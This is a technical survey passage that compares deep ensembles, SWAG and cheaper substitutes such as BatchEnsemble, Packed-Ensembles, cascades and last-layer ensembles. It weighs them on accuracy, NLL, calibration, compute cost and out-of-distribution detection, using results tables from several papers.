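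## Accuracy and calibration on ordinary test images

On ordinary test images, a deep ensemble usually improves accuracy, NLL and calibration. SWAG's accuracy gain comes almost entirely from the SWA mean, and sampling around that mean mostly affects NLL and calibration.

### How much a deep ensemble gains

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combined up to ten Inception convolutional networks on ImageNet. Top-1 error is one minus accuracy. Top-5 error is the fraction of images whose true class is not among the five most probable classes.

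| Networks | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.17% | 6.13% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.46% | 5.27% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.71% | 4.96% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.10% | 4.64% | 0.809 |
| 7 | 18.86% | 4.49% | 0.797 |
| 10 | 18.68% | 4.36% | 0.789 |

Five networks achieve 88% of the error reduction seen with ten:

$$\frac{22.17 - 19.10}{22.17 - 18.68} \approx 0.88$$

The share is also 88% for NLL. The variance formula for the Brier score predicts 89%, so top-1 error follows nearly the same curve here, although no theorem guarantees this. Doubling the ensemble from five to ten members lowers top-1 error by another 0.43 percentage points.

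The useful ensemble size differs between tasks. Sørensen and colleagues drew 100 random ensembles of each size from a pool of 20 networks that classify sleep recordings, and the gains on validation data became small only beyond about ten members.

An NLL reduction of 0.150 means that an ensemble of five networks gives the true class a probability about 16% higher than a single network does, as a geometric mean over the test images ($e^{0.150} \approx 1.16$). *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) puts the usual increase at roughly 20% for image benchmarks and less than 1% for its own classifiers of graph data.

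The original ImageNet results include neither ECE nor temperature scaling, so they don't show how much of the NLL gain comes from accuracy rather than calibration. Ashukha and colleagues later measured the NLL of ResNet-50 ensembles on ImageNet, using the best temperature for each. The NLL was 0.935 for one network, 0.823 for five, 0.805 for ten and 0.788 for fifty. Most of the benefit therefore remains after temperature scaling. Top-1 error fell from 23.8% with one network to 21.2% with five.

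Stronger networks still gain from ensembling. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) reports ImageNet results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. An ensemble of three reached 82.19% accuracy, compared with 80.67% for a single network, and had the lowest NLL in the comparison (0.65). Ensembling therefore removed about 8% of the single network's errors, compared with 11% for three Inception networks. Temperature scaling improved the ensemble's calibration further, so averaging alone had not fully corrected it.

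*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five random seeds. MC dropout, the third method in the table, keeps dropout on at test time and averages several passes through one network.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 3.4% |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 2.1% |
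| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.7% |

The ensemble had a mean predictive entropy of 0.136, almost double the single network's 0.073. Its lower ECE fits the earlier explanation that averaging makes overconfident networks less confident. Dropout improved NLL and ECE but slightly reduced accuracy, so calibration can improve even when accuracy does not.

In *VIKING* (2025), which proposes a new variational method, an ensemble of five models had the best predictive performance but not the best calibration.

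### What SWAG gains from the mean and from sampling

Maddox and colleagues compare SWAG with both ordinary training and SWA. The comparison with SWA is needed to see what the covariance contributes. In the tables below, SGD means a single network with ordinary training, and the CIFAR-100 figures are averages over three runs.

| Accuracy | SGD | SWA | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 73.15% | 74.30% | 74.77% |
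| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 78.50% | 80.19% | 79.90% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 80.76% | 82.40% | 82.23% |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 77.79% | 78.60% | 78.59% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 78.39% | 78.92% | 79.08% |

SWA raised accuracy in all five cases. Sampling then changed it by less than half a point, raising it in two cases and lowering it in three. For Wide ResNet-28-10, the drop of 0.17 points is about as large as the standard deviation between runs. On ImageNet, SWA and SWAG used ten extra epochs of training on top of a pretrained network, so longer training may explain some of their lead over SGD.

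Sampling matters more for NLL. The next table adds a third single-network baseline, SWA with temperature scaling.

| NLL | SGD | SWA | SWA, scaled | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 1.731 | 1.278 | 1.039 | 0.948 |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.660 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.796 | 0.668 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 0.909 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.830 |
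| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.823 | 0.821 |

For Wide ResNet-28-10, replacing the SGD solution with the SWA mean lowered NLL by 0.127, and sampling lowered it by another 0.061. Sampling accounted for 27% to 45% of the total reduction in four of the five cases. In the fifth, ResNet-152, it accounted for 93% because SWA alone hardly changed NLL.

Scaling the SWA network with a single temperature gave between 73% and 96% of the NLL reduction that sampling gave. SWAG still had lower NLL in every case, even without temperature scaling. Scaling SWAG as well should only increase this advantage, apart from errors in fitting the temperature. But the advantage over a scaled SWA network was small except for VGG-16, and SWAG needs 30 networks per prediction to achieve it.

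| ECE | SGD | SWA | SWA, scaled | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 18.70% | 15.14% | 2.91% | 3.95% |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 10.12% | 7.00% | 1.75% | 5.87% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 4.79% | 6.84% | 2.20% | 1.13% |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 5.45% | 5.09% | 1.90% | 2.04% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 4.78% | 6.05% | 1.83% | 2.79% |

SWA alone made calibration worse for Wide ResNet-28-10 and ResNet-152, even though it improved their accuracy and NLL. Sampling brought ECE below that of SGD in all five cases. Scaled SWA had a lower ECE than SWAG in four of them, but SWAG had the lower NLL in all five. This is possible because NLL improves when confidence is reduced on the images the model is likely to misclassify, while ECE is mostly insensitive to which images are affected. A temperature applies the same correction to every image, whereas sampling lowers confidence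 most where the sampled networks disagree.

SWAG's ECE of 5.87% for PreResNet-164 looks unusually high. The version with only the diagonal covariance had an ECE of 2.39% on the same network, but a higher NLL (0.684). The full covariance may have spread the samples so widely that the predictions became underconfident, which ECE penalises just as it does overconfidence, but these figures alone aren't enough to confirm that.

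Sampling improves calibration little if the SWA network is already well calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the SWA version of Wide ResNet-28-10 had an ECE of 0.87%. Sampling barely changed the ECE, to 0.88%, and raised NLL slightly, from 0.108 to 0.112. The two other CIFAR-10 networks started with larger calibration errors, and sampling lowered both their ECE and their NLL.

Later results are also mixed. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) compared SWAG, using 64 samples, with SGD on two image datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

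| Network and data | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 90.9% | 0.308 | 3.9% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | SWAG | 91.8% | 0.251 | 0.9% |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | SGD | 89.6% | 0.293 | 2.2% |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | SWAG | 90.0% | 0.342 | 4.3% |

On Fashion-MNIST, SWAG was about as accurate as SGD, but its NLL was clearly higher and its ECE nearly twice as high. SWAG depends on the learning rate, so the higher NLL and ECE may come from poor tuning rather than a weakness of the method on small networks. Either way, users need to check whether SWAG improves calibration.

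Gillis and Trappenberg credit SWAG with good in-distribution calibration from one training run. That fairly describes the CIFAR and ImageNet results but is too general to cover those in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026). That paper found SWAG competitive in accuracy on text and medical-record data, but a deep ensemble was stronger on the main predictive measures.

### Three ensemble members against one SWAG solution

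Maddox and colleagues also compared SWAG directly with deep ensembles, for PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Training runs | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SGD network | 1 | 78.5% | 0.947 |
| One SWAG solution | 1 | 79.9% | 0.660 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 3 | 82.1% | 0.692 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | Not reported | 0.648 |
| Three SWAG solutions combined | 3 | Not reported | 0.618 |

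One SWAG solution had a lower NLL than an ensemble of three networks, although it misclassified 2.2% more of the test images. Maddox and colleagues attribute the lower NLL to SWAG's better calibration. The ensemble needed five networks to beat SWAG's NLL, which took five times as much training. A small MultiSWAG, which combined three SWAG solutions, did better than an ensemble of five ordinary networks, though Jordahn and colleagues later found that this kind of advantage disappears in large ensembles.

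This result does not establish that SWAG is worth nearly five networks. The ensemble members were ordinary SGD networks without weight averaging, which lowers this network's NLL by 0.21 even without sampling. The ensemble also had no fitted temperature. Its members had an average ECE of about 10%, and averaging three of them may not have removed all of that overconfidence.

### Why the ranking depends on temperature

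Comparing each method at its own best temperature, as Ashukha and colleagues recommend, can reverse a ranking. In the cat-and-dog example, temperature scaling lowers classifier B's NLL from 0.929 to 0.500, which moves it ahead of classifier C, whose NLL is 0.673.

They call the log-likelihood at that temperature the calibrated log-likelihood. The CIFAR datasets have no separate validation set for fitting the temperature, and taking images from the training set would make the networks weaker than those in other papers. Ashukha and colleagues therefore use the test set in a way that avoids scoring any image with a temperature fitted to it:

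1. Split the test images at random into two halves.
2. Fit the temperature on each half and compute the log-likelihood on the other.
3. Repeat with five random splits and average the results.

Temperature scaling changed how the methods compared. On CIFAR-10, dropout, variational inference and a Laplace approximation (a Gaussian fitted to the curvature around one trained network) seemed to offer a larger improvement over a single ordinary network at the default temperature. After scaling, the single network came close to all three for every architecture except VGG-16. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles ranked first for VGG-16 and Wide ResNet-28-10 only after scaling.

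The gains from ensembling and SWAG are smaller after scaling but don't disappear. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten networks had a calibrated NLL 24% to 34% lower than a single network's, depending on the network design. Ten SWAG samples lowered it by 7% to 23%.

Thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) is more elaborate than ECE but doesn't solve the ranking problem. It examines the probabilities of all classes, not just the top one, and adjusts its bins so that each holds the same number of predictions. It also ignores probabilities below a chosen threshold, which matters with 100 classes because most probabilities are close to zero and their tiny errors would dominate the average. Ashukha and colleagues found that the order of the methods changed with the threshold and the number of bins, even when every method had its best temperature. They consider TACE useful for studying one model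 but unreliable for comparing several.

Accuracy-confidence curves, which appear in the original deep ensembles paper, have a related flaw. They plot a classifier's accuracy on the images where its confidence exceeds a threshold. Two classifiers with different temperatures keep different numbers of images at the same threshold, so the curves compare accuracy on sets of different sizes. Rejecting the same share of images from each classifier, starting with the least confident, makes the comparison fairer.

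Calibrated log-likelihood is limited too, because it tracks accuracy so closely that it mostly ranks methods by how often they are right. It also does not reflect SWAG's advantage of working without a validation set. It suits users who can fit a temperature, but the unscaled results are more relevant to those without labelled validation images.

### How many ensemble members SWAG is worth

An NLL difference of 0.02 is hard to interpret, because the same difference may be large for one network and trivial for another. Ashukha and colleagues convert such differences into a number of ensemble members. The deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) of method $m$ with $k$ samples is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that performs at least as well:

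$$\text{DEE}_m(k) = \min\left\{\, l \ge 1 \;:\; \text{CLL}_{\text{DE}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_m(k) \,\right\}$$

CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, averaged over repeated runs, and DE stands for deep ensemble. Linear interpolation fills in the values between whole numbers. For example, if ensembles of two and three networks have CLLs of −0.75 and −0.71, a method with a CLL of −0.73 has a DEE of 2.5. Building this scale required training 1,024 networks, 128 for each of four designs on each of the two CIFAR datasets.

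SWAG's scores were as follows.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 10 samples | CIFAR-10, 100 samples | CIFAR-100, 10 samples | CIFAR-100, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| PreResNet-110 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| PreResNet-164 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.0 |

With 100 samples, SWAG thus performs about as well as an ensemble of two to six independently trained networks. That is a good result for one training run, and much better than dropout, which never exceeded the equivalent of 1.5 networks. But it is a poor result for 100 forward passes, since the equivalent ensemble needs only two to six. Going from 50 to 100 samples raised SWAG's score by at most 0.7, as expected of a method that samples a single basin.

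A single network sampled from SWAG is less accurate than an ordinary network, with an error of 27.8% compared with 22.7% for PreResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. Averaging five samples lowered the error to 22.3%, and averaging 100 lowered it to 20.7%. For PreResNet-164, averaging 100 samples still gave a higher error than an ensemble of five networks, at 19.5% compared with 17.5%.

We can also use the DEE scores to roughly check the direct comparison above. If an ensemble's NLL falls in proportion to $1/M$, the unscaled results for three and five members imply that one SWAG solution with 30 samples is equivalent to a little over four members. Interpolating between the DEE scores for 10 and 50 samples gives about three. The difference of about one member is in the direction that Ashukha and colleagues predict, but it isn't a precise estimate of the effect of temperature because the two studies trained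 their networks somewhat differently.

These scores may understate how well SWAG performs when carefully tuned, because Ashukha and colleagues mostly reused published settings and did not search for the best learning rate. But the deep ensembles did not use weight averaging, which would have improved their members too.

The scores also may not carry over to larger datasets. Ashukha and colleagues report no SWAG score for ImageNet. The method closest to SWAG that they tested there is fast geometric ensembling, which averages the predictions of snapshots from short learning-rate cycles late in one training run. With 50 snapshots, it matched a deep ensemble of 2.4 to 7.5 members on the CIFAR datasets, but only 1.5 on ImageNet.

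## The cost in training, memory and prediction, and cheaper substitutes

On the CIFAR datasets, 100 SWAG samples match a deep ensemble of two to six members. SWAG needs less training than the ensemble but more storage and more computation per prediction, so the better choice depends on which of these resources is scarce.

### Cost formulas

Let $P$ be the number of weights in one network, $N$ the number of training images and $E$ the number of epochs of ordinary training. An ensemble has $M$ members. SWAG stores $R$ deviation vectors (the rank, written $K$ in the SWAG formulas), and prediction averages $S$ sampled networks in total. Jordahn and colleagues list how the costs grow, leaving out constant factors:

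| Method | Training | Memory | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | $NPE$ | $P$ | $P$ |
| Deep ensemble | $MNPE$ | $MP$ | $MP$ |
| SWAG | $NP(E+R)$ | $PR$ | $SPR$ |
| MultiSWAG | $MNP(E+R)$ | $MPR$ | $SPR$ |

The first two rows are simple. Every epoch sends $N$ images through $P$ weights, and an ensemble does everything $M$ times.

SWAG stores exactly $(R+2)P$ numbers, for the mean, the mean square and the $R$ deviations. Its prediction compute also includes a factor of $R$, because drawing one network requires multiplying a $P \times R$ matrix by a random vector. For image classifiers, this step adds much less compute than the factor suggests. Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022) report in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* that one forward pass through Wide ResNet-28-10 takes 5.95 billion multiply-add operations for a CIFAR image. The network has about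 36.5 million weights, so a pass uses each weight about 163 times. Drawing a network at rank 20 takes about 0.73 billion operations, or 12% of one pass, and the same draw can serve thousands of images. In practice, SWAG's prediction compute is therefore close to $S$ forward passes per image.

The $E+R$ in the training column depends on the schedule. Wilson and Izmailov count MultiSWAG's training as taking no more compute than an ensemble's, which is right for their schedule. The original SWAG recipe takes its snapshots during the last 140 or so of the usual 300 epochs, so it adds no training. Jordahn and colleagues start from a finished network and train it for $R$ more epochs, saving one snapshot after each. They trained Wide ResNet-28-10 for 25 epochs on top of 200, and the smaller Wide ResNet-16-4 for 100 on top of 100, which doubled its training. The advantage is that the plain ensemble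 and its SWAG version start from the same trained networks, so differences between them can't come from the first stage of training.

### A budget for Wide ResNet-28-10

Suppose every training run on CIFAR lasts 300 epochs, and each SWAG solution has 20 stored deviations and 30 samples.

| | Single network | Ensemble of five | SWAG | MultiSWAG with five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training epochs | 300 | 1,500 | 300 | 1,500 |
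| Copies of the weights | 1 | 5 | 22 | 110 |
| Storage at 4 bytes per weight | 0.15 GB | 0.73 GB | 3.2 GB | 16 GB |
| Forward passes per image | 1 | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Multiply-adds per image | 6 billion | 30 billion | 179 billion | 893 billion |

SWAG also has to recompute the batch-normalisation statistics for each sampled network. With all 50,000 training images and 30 samples, that takes 1.5 million forward passes. A training step takes roughly as long as three forward passes, because the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward one, so the update adds the equivalent of ten epochs. This is manageable if the update is done once and the 30 networks are kept, though storing them takes 30 copies of the weights instead of 22. Repeating the update for every new batch of test images would be impractical.

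Training SWAG takes 1,200 fewer epochs than training a five-member ensemble, which saves about 180 million forward passes. But SWAG needs 25 more passes than the ensemble to classify each image, so after about seven million images it has used more computation overall. A busy online service could classify that many images within days, while a research group analysing a fixed collection may never do so.

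SWAG suits someone who can do only one training run and has few predictions to make. An ensemble suits someone who uses most of their compute on prediction, and training it on five machines takes no longer than training SWAG. MultiSWAG's extra storage and forward passes are hard to justify unless the ensemble has to stay small. MultiSWA avoids both by keeping only the SWA mean of each run.

If there is room to store only one network, Jordahn and colleagues suggest a last-layer Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian over the last layer's weights and leaves the other weights fixed. The last layer of Wide ResNet-28-10 has 6,410 weights for ten classes, so their full covariance matrix would have 41 million entries, more than the number of weights in the whole network. With a diagonal matrix, the method needed almost no extra storage and lowered NLL on CIFAR-10 from 0.215 to 0.187 and ECE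 from 3.3% to 1.6%. SWAG reached an NLL of 0.146 and an ECE of 0.6%.

### The cost of tuning SWAG

The budget above excludes the search for a good SWAG learning rate. Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 learning rates for each trained network. For Wide ResNet-28-10, this took $21 \times 25 = 525$ epochs on top of the 200 for ordinary training, or 725 epochs per tuned SWAG solution. For Wide ResNet-16-4, the search took 2,100 epochs, compared with 100 for ordinary training.

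On CIFAR-10, one tuned SWAG solution had an NLL of 0.146, compared with 0.161 for ensembles of two and 0.134 for ensembles of five. If an ensemble's NLL is linear in $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of members, SWAG matched an ensemble of about three. The reported figures for ten and twenty members fit this relation well. Training three members takes 600 epochs. SWAG took more than that with the full search, and would have taken 225 epochs without it.

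A practitioner could probably tune the learning rate on one network and reuse it for others of the same design. That would cut a five-run MultiSWAG from 3,625 epochs to 1,625, though a plain ensemble of five still needs only 1,000. Anyone who reports SWAG as needing one training run should say how they found the learning rate.

### BatchEnsemble

Deep ensembles need a lot of compute and memory, which has led to many substitutes that need less. Early-exit cascades keep most of a deep ensemble's benefits, and so do Packed-Ensembles if the network is wide enough. BatchEnsemble often keeps almost none of them. Ensembles built from a single trained network can detect unfamiliar images well, but they lack a deep ensemble's gain in accuracy.

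BatchEnsemble stores one weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives each member $i$ two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's weights are

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate members need 4 million weights and BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000. A member never has to build its own matrix, because

$$W_i x = r_i \circ \left(W (s_i \circ x)\right)$$

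so it scales the inputs, applies the shared matrix and scales the outputs. All members can run together in one large batch.

This saves memory but hardly any arithmetic, since every member still needs its own multiplication by $W$. Training may not be much faster either. Zamyatin and colleagues trained a single ResNet-18 in 15 minutes, an ensemble of four in 75 and a BatchEnsemble of four in 61. Their BatchEnsemble training repeated every image for each member. The original implementation instead splits each minibatch among the members, which is faster but shows each member only a quarter of the images per epoch.

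In January 2026, Zamyatin and colleagues reported that BatchEnsemble behaves like a single network. On CIFAR-10, it had an accuracy of 93.8%, an NLL of 0.230 and an ECE of 3.2%. These results were almost the same as the single network's and clearly worse than the deep ensemble's. On heavily corrupted images, its accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 55.8% for the single network and 57.5% for the ensemble. With SVHN as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.888 for BatchEnsemble, 0.893 for the single network and 0.924 for the ensemble.

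The likely reason is that the members barely differ. Their mutual information on SVHN was 0.010, compared with 0.277 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members gave nearly identical labels even for pictures of clothing, and their weight vectors pointed in almost the same direction. The construction makes this plausible, because dividing one member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, always gives a matrix of rank 1, which would almost never happen with two separately trained networks.

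The result may not hold for large networks. Zamyatin and colleagues trained only ResNet-18, for 75 epochs. BatchEnsemble's gains were larger in its original paper, which used wider networks and 250 to 375 epochs. Laurent and colleagues got mixed results on CIFAR-100. With Wide ResNet-28-10, BatchEnsemble raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.3% and AUROC on SVHN from 0.642 to 0.782. With ResNet-50, it lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 66.6%, which makes it a poor default.

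### Packed-Ensembles

Packed-Ensembles use grouped convolutions to make the members smaller and fully independent. An ordinary convolutional layer connects every input channel to every output channel, while a grouped convolution divides the channels into groups and connects them only within a group. If the groups stay separate from the first layer to the last, one wide network contains several narrow ones that share no weights, and a single pass runs them all.

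Dividing a layer's width by $M$ would leave each member very small, so Laurent and colleagues widen the whole network by a factor $\alpha$. Each member then has $\alpha/M$ of the original width. They can also split each member's own channels into $\gamma$ groups. A layer's size relative to the original is

$$M \cdot \left(\frac{\alpha}{M}\right)^2 \cdot \frac{1}{\gamma} = \frac{\alpha^2}{M\gamma}$$

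A packed ensemble with $M = 4$ members, $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ has as many weights as one ordinary network. Raising $\alpha$ to $M$ makes it as large as a deep ensemble.

The table shows their results for Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with four members in every ensemble, $\alpha = \gamma = 2$ and SVHN as the OOD set.

| | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Packed-Ensemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
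| Weights | 36.5 million | 36.6 million | 19.4 million | 146 million |
| Multiply-adds | 6.0 billion | 23.8 billion | 4.1 billion | 23.8 billion |
| Accuracy | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| NLL | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.133 | 0.143 |
| ECE | 2.9% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| AUROC | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| FPR@95 | 20.4% | 22.1% | 11.1% | 12.5% |

The packed ensemble beat the deep ensemble on every measure with about an eighth of the weights. Some of its lead may come from model selection, because Laurent and colleagues picked the epoch at which the packed ensemble as a whole was most accurate, but picked the best epoch separately for each member of the deep ensemble. Still, the result suggests that Wide ResNet-28-10 is much larger than CIFAR-10 requires, so its width can be divided among ensemble members with little loss in performance.

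A packed ensemble has less spare width to use when the network is smaller or the data is harder. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 75.1% for the single network, 76.4% for the packed ensemble and 78.2% for the deep ensemble. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the packed ensemble had 2.3 times the weights of a single network but was only 0.1 points more accurate (77.9%), while a deep ensemble reached 79.2%. A version of ResNet-50 with about 15 times as many weights had more spare width, and its packed ensemble achieved over half of the deep ensemble's gain with about as many weights as the single network.

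On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 packed ensemble looks better on out-of-distribution detection than on accuracy. With mutual information as the score, it had an AUROC of 0.882 for detecting images of textures, compared with 0.834 for the deep ensemble. The single network's 0.809 isn't directly comparable, because Laurent and colleagues used its confidence as the score.

With Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble unexpectedly had a worse ECE than the single network, 22.9% against 15.6%. The networks were trained with mixup and softened labels, so the likely cause is underconfidence, which averaging makes worse. The packed ensemble's ECE of 8.9% is therefore weak evidence for packing, since fitting a temperature would probably have lowered the deep ensemble's ECE a lot.

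Counting operations also overstates the speed-up, because graphics processors handle grouped convolutions inefficiently. Laurent and colleagues timed ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with four members:

| | Single network | Packed-Ensemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per epoch, 32-bit numbers | 37 | 180 | 145 |
| Seconds per epoch, 16-bit numbers | 22 | 51 | 85 |
| Images per second at prediction, 16-bit | 5,718 | 3,406 | 1,609 |

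With 32-bit numbers, the packed ensemble trained more slowly than four separate networks, but with 16-bit numbers it took 60% of their training time and predicted about twice as fast.

### Early-exit cascades

A cascade keeps the full-sized members but does not run all of them on every image. It runs the first member, then runs the next only if the first prediction is too uncertain.

The usual rule passes every image whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold to the next ensemble member. This works well for accuracy, but Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, found it inefficient when the task is to accept or reject predictions. Suppose a system accepts predictions with a confidence above 0.7. If the first member's confidence is 0.2, the system will almost certainly reject the image whatever the second member predicts. The second member is likely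 to change the decision only for images near 0.7, so their cascade passes on only the images within a window around the decision threshold.

With a window that covers ten percentiles on each side, the second member runs on 20% of the images, so the ensemble averages 1.2 forward passes per image instead of 2. Xia and Bouganis tested this with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using networks trained and published by Laurent and colleagues. Coverage at 5% risk is the share of images that the classifier can accept while at most 5% of the accepted predictions are wrong.

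| | Coverage at 5% risk | Multiply-adds | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 54.2% | 4.1 billion | 826 |
| Ensemble of two | 57.5% | 8.2 billion | 439 |
| Cascade of two | 57.0% | 4.9 billion | 687 |
| Packed-Ensemble of four | 53.7% | 9.3 billion | 335 |

The cascade kept 85% of the ensemble's gain while using 20% more arithmetic than a single network. The packed ensemble did slightly worse than the single network, which is consistent with ResNet-50 having little spare width on ImageNet. In the accept-or-reject comparison, the cascade also did better than a larger single network that used the same amount of computation, for both families of networks tested.

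The main results are for ensembles of two. In principle, the saving grows with the size of the ensemble. If an ensemble of five ran one member on every image and the other four on only 20% of images, it would average 1.8 passes per image instead of 5.

A cascade doesn't save any training or storage, and the prediction for an image inside the window still isn't ready until every member has run. The cascade also reproduces the ensemble only near the threshold the window was set for. Elsewhere the scores come from the first member alone, so AUROC, which covers all thresholds, is not a suitable measure. The evidence also doesn't cover calibration, which Xia and Bouganis treat as a separate task.

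Unfamiliar images can slow a cascade down. To keep 95% of ID images, the threshold must lie in the upper tail of their uncertainty scores, and many OOD images have scores in the same range. A window set on ID images then catches far more than 20% of a mixed stream. Xia and Bouganis propose setting the window by percentiles of the incoming images' scores, which needs no labels. In all their tests, cascades with this change detected OOD images at least as well as single networks that used the same amount of computation.

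### Ensembles built from one trained network

The members of a last-layer ensemble share every layer except the final one. One pass computes the features of an image, and several small classifiers, called heads, each turn those features into a prediction. On Wide ResNet-28-10, 32 heads for ten classes would have about 205,000 weights, or 0.6% of the network.

The weakness is that the heads end up nearly identical. If the features are fixed, training a linear head with the usual loss is a convex problem, so different random starts lead towards the same solution. Forcing the heads' weights to be orthogonal makes the weights differ but changes the predictions much less.

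Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, instead penalise correlation between the heads' activations. Each head first maps the features to a short vector. For a batch of $B$ images, let the rows of $Z$ hold these centred vectors for all heads side by side, with $D$ columns in total. The method adds a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{D}\left\| \frac{1}{B} Z^\top Z - I \right\|_F^2$$

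to the training loss, which is zero when all the activations are uncorrelated and have unit variance.

The covariance penalty restores disagreement between the heads. In a test on a small network with ten heads, the variance between predictions on CIFAR-10 images was 0.00005 with orthogonal weights and 0.0093 with the penalty, compared with 0.0221 for ten separate networks. The ECE was 13.5%, 9.0% and 3.5%, respectively.

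But disagreement created in this way doesn't necessarily improve detection. With the same small network, AUROC for detecting unseen CIFAR-10 classes was 0.591 with the penalty, compared with 0.623 for a single network's confidence and 0.666 for the deep ensemble. On a stronger ResNet-18, 32 heads with the penalty had near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs of 0.858 and 0.912, about the same as the 0.859 and 0.909 from the network's softmax confidence. A detector based on distances to the training images' features did better than both. The penalty also needs tuning. At eight times the best strength, near-OOD AUROC fell to 0.765 and ECE rose to about 20%. On this evidence, a last-layer ensemble can give somewhat better calibrated probabilities in one pass, but it doesn't replace a deep ensemble as a detector.

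A more promising approach changes a hidden layer at random and then repairs the damage. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, builds each member from a finished network in three steps:

1. Add random noise to the weights of one hidden layer. Its output for an image $x$ changes from $h(x)$ to $\tilde h(x)$.
2. Run a set of training images through the changed layer.
3. Refit the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ of the next layer, so that its output on those images is as close as possible to what it was before.

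The third step is a least-squares problem with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large changes:

$$\min_{W', b'} \sum_{i} \left\| W' \tilde h(x_i) + b' - \left(W h(x_i) + b\right) \right\|^2 + \lambda \left\|W' - W\right\|^2 + \lambda \left\|b' - b\right\|^2$$

It has an exact solution, so no further training is necessary. Writing $\Delta(x) = \tilde h(x) - h(x)$, the error that remains in the next layer's output for a new image is

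$$W \left[ \Delta(x) - \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, \Delta(x_i) \right]$$

where the least-squares fit determines the coefficients $\alpha_i(x)$. The correction thus removes whatever part of the change one could predict from the training images. For a familiar image that is nearly all of it, and the members agree. For an unfamiliar image the prediction may fail, and then each member is wrong in its own way. It may also succeed, in which case the members agree and the method misses the image.

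Quint compared the method with SWAG and a deep ensemble of five, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets.

| | SWAG | Perturb and Correct | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Near-OOD AUROC | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.911 |
| Far-OOD AUROC | 0.942 | 0.951 | 0.946 |

Perturb and Correct detected OOD images slightly better than the deep ensemble did, but its accuracy was about the same as that of the network it started from (95.7%), because the correction makes every member reproduce the original network's predictions on familiar images, including its mistakes.

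The original network took 8,010 seconds to train, and building the ensemble added at most about 100. Training fifty separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds. Prediction is no faster, at 7.5 milliseconds per image compared with 7.3 for a deep ensemble of the same size.

The method also works on a large pretrained network. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, using 20 members lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 80.8%, but improved NLL from 0.848 to 0.805 and ECE from 9.1% to 5.4%. Some of the improvement may come from the temperature that Quint fitted to the ensemble. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.735 with the network's own confidence to 0.765 with the ensemble.

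## How well the two methods detect images unlike the training data

Deep ensembles detect unfamiliar images somewhat better than single networks in most published tests. SWAG often does too, but its results vary more between networks and datasets. For both methods, the choice of uncertainty score can matter more than the number of networks.

### From a score to a decision

To detect unfamiliar images, the system computes an uncertainty score $u(x)$ for each new image, flags the image if the score is above a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise accepts the predicted class. Choosing $\tau$ requires only ID images. For example, one can score 1,000 ID images that the network hasn't trained on, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the 950th as $\tau$, which accepts 95% of them. How many unfamiliar images this threshold accepts can't be known until such images are available.

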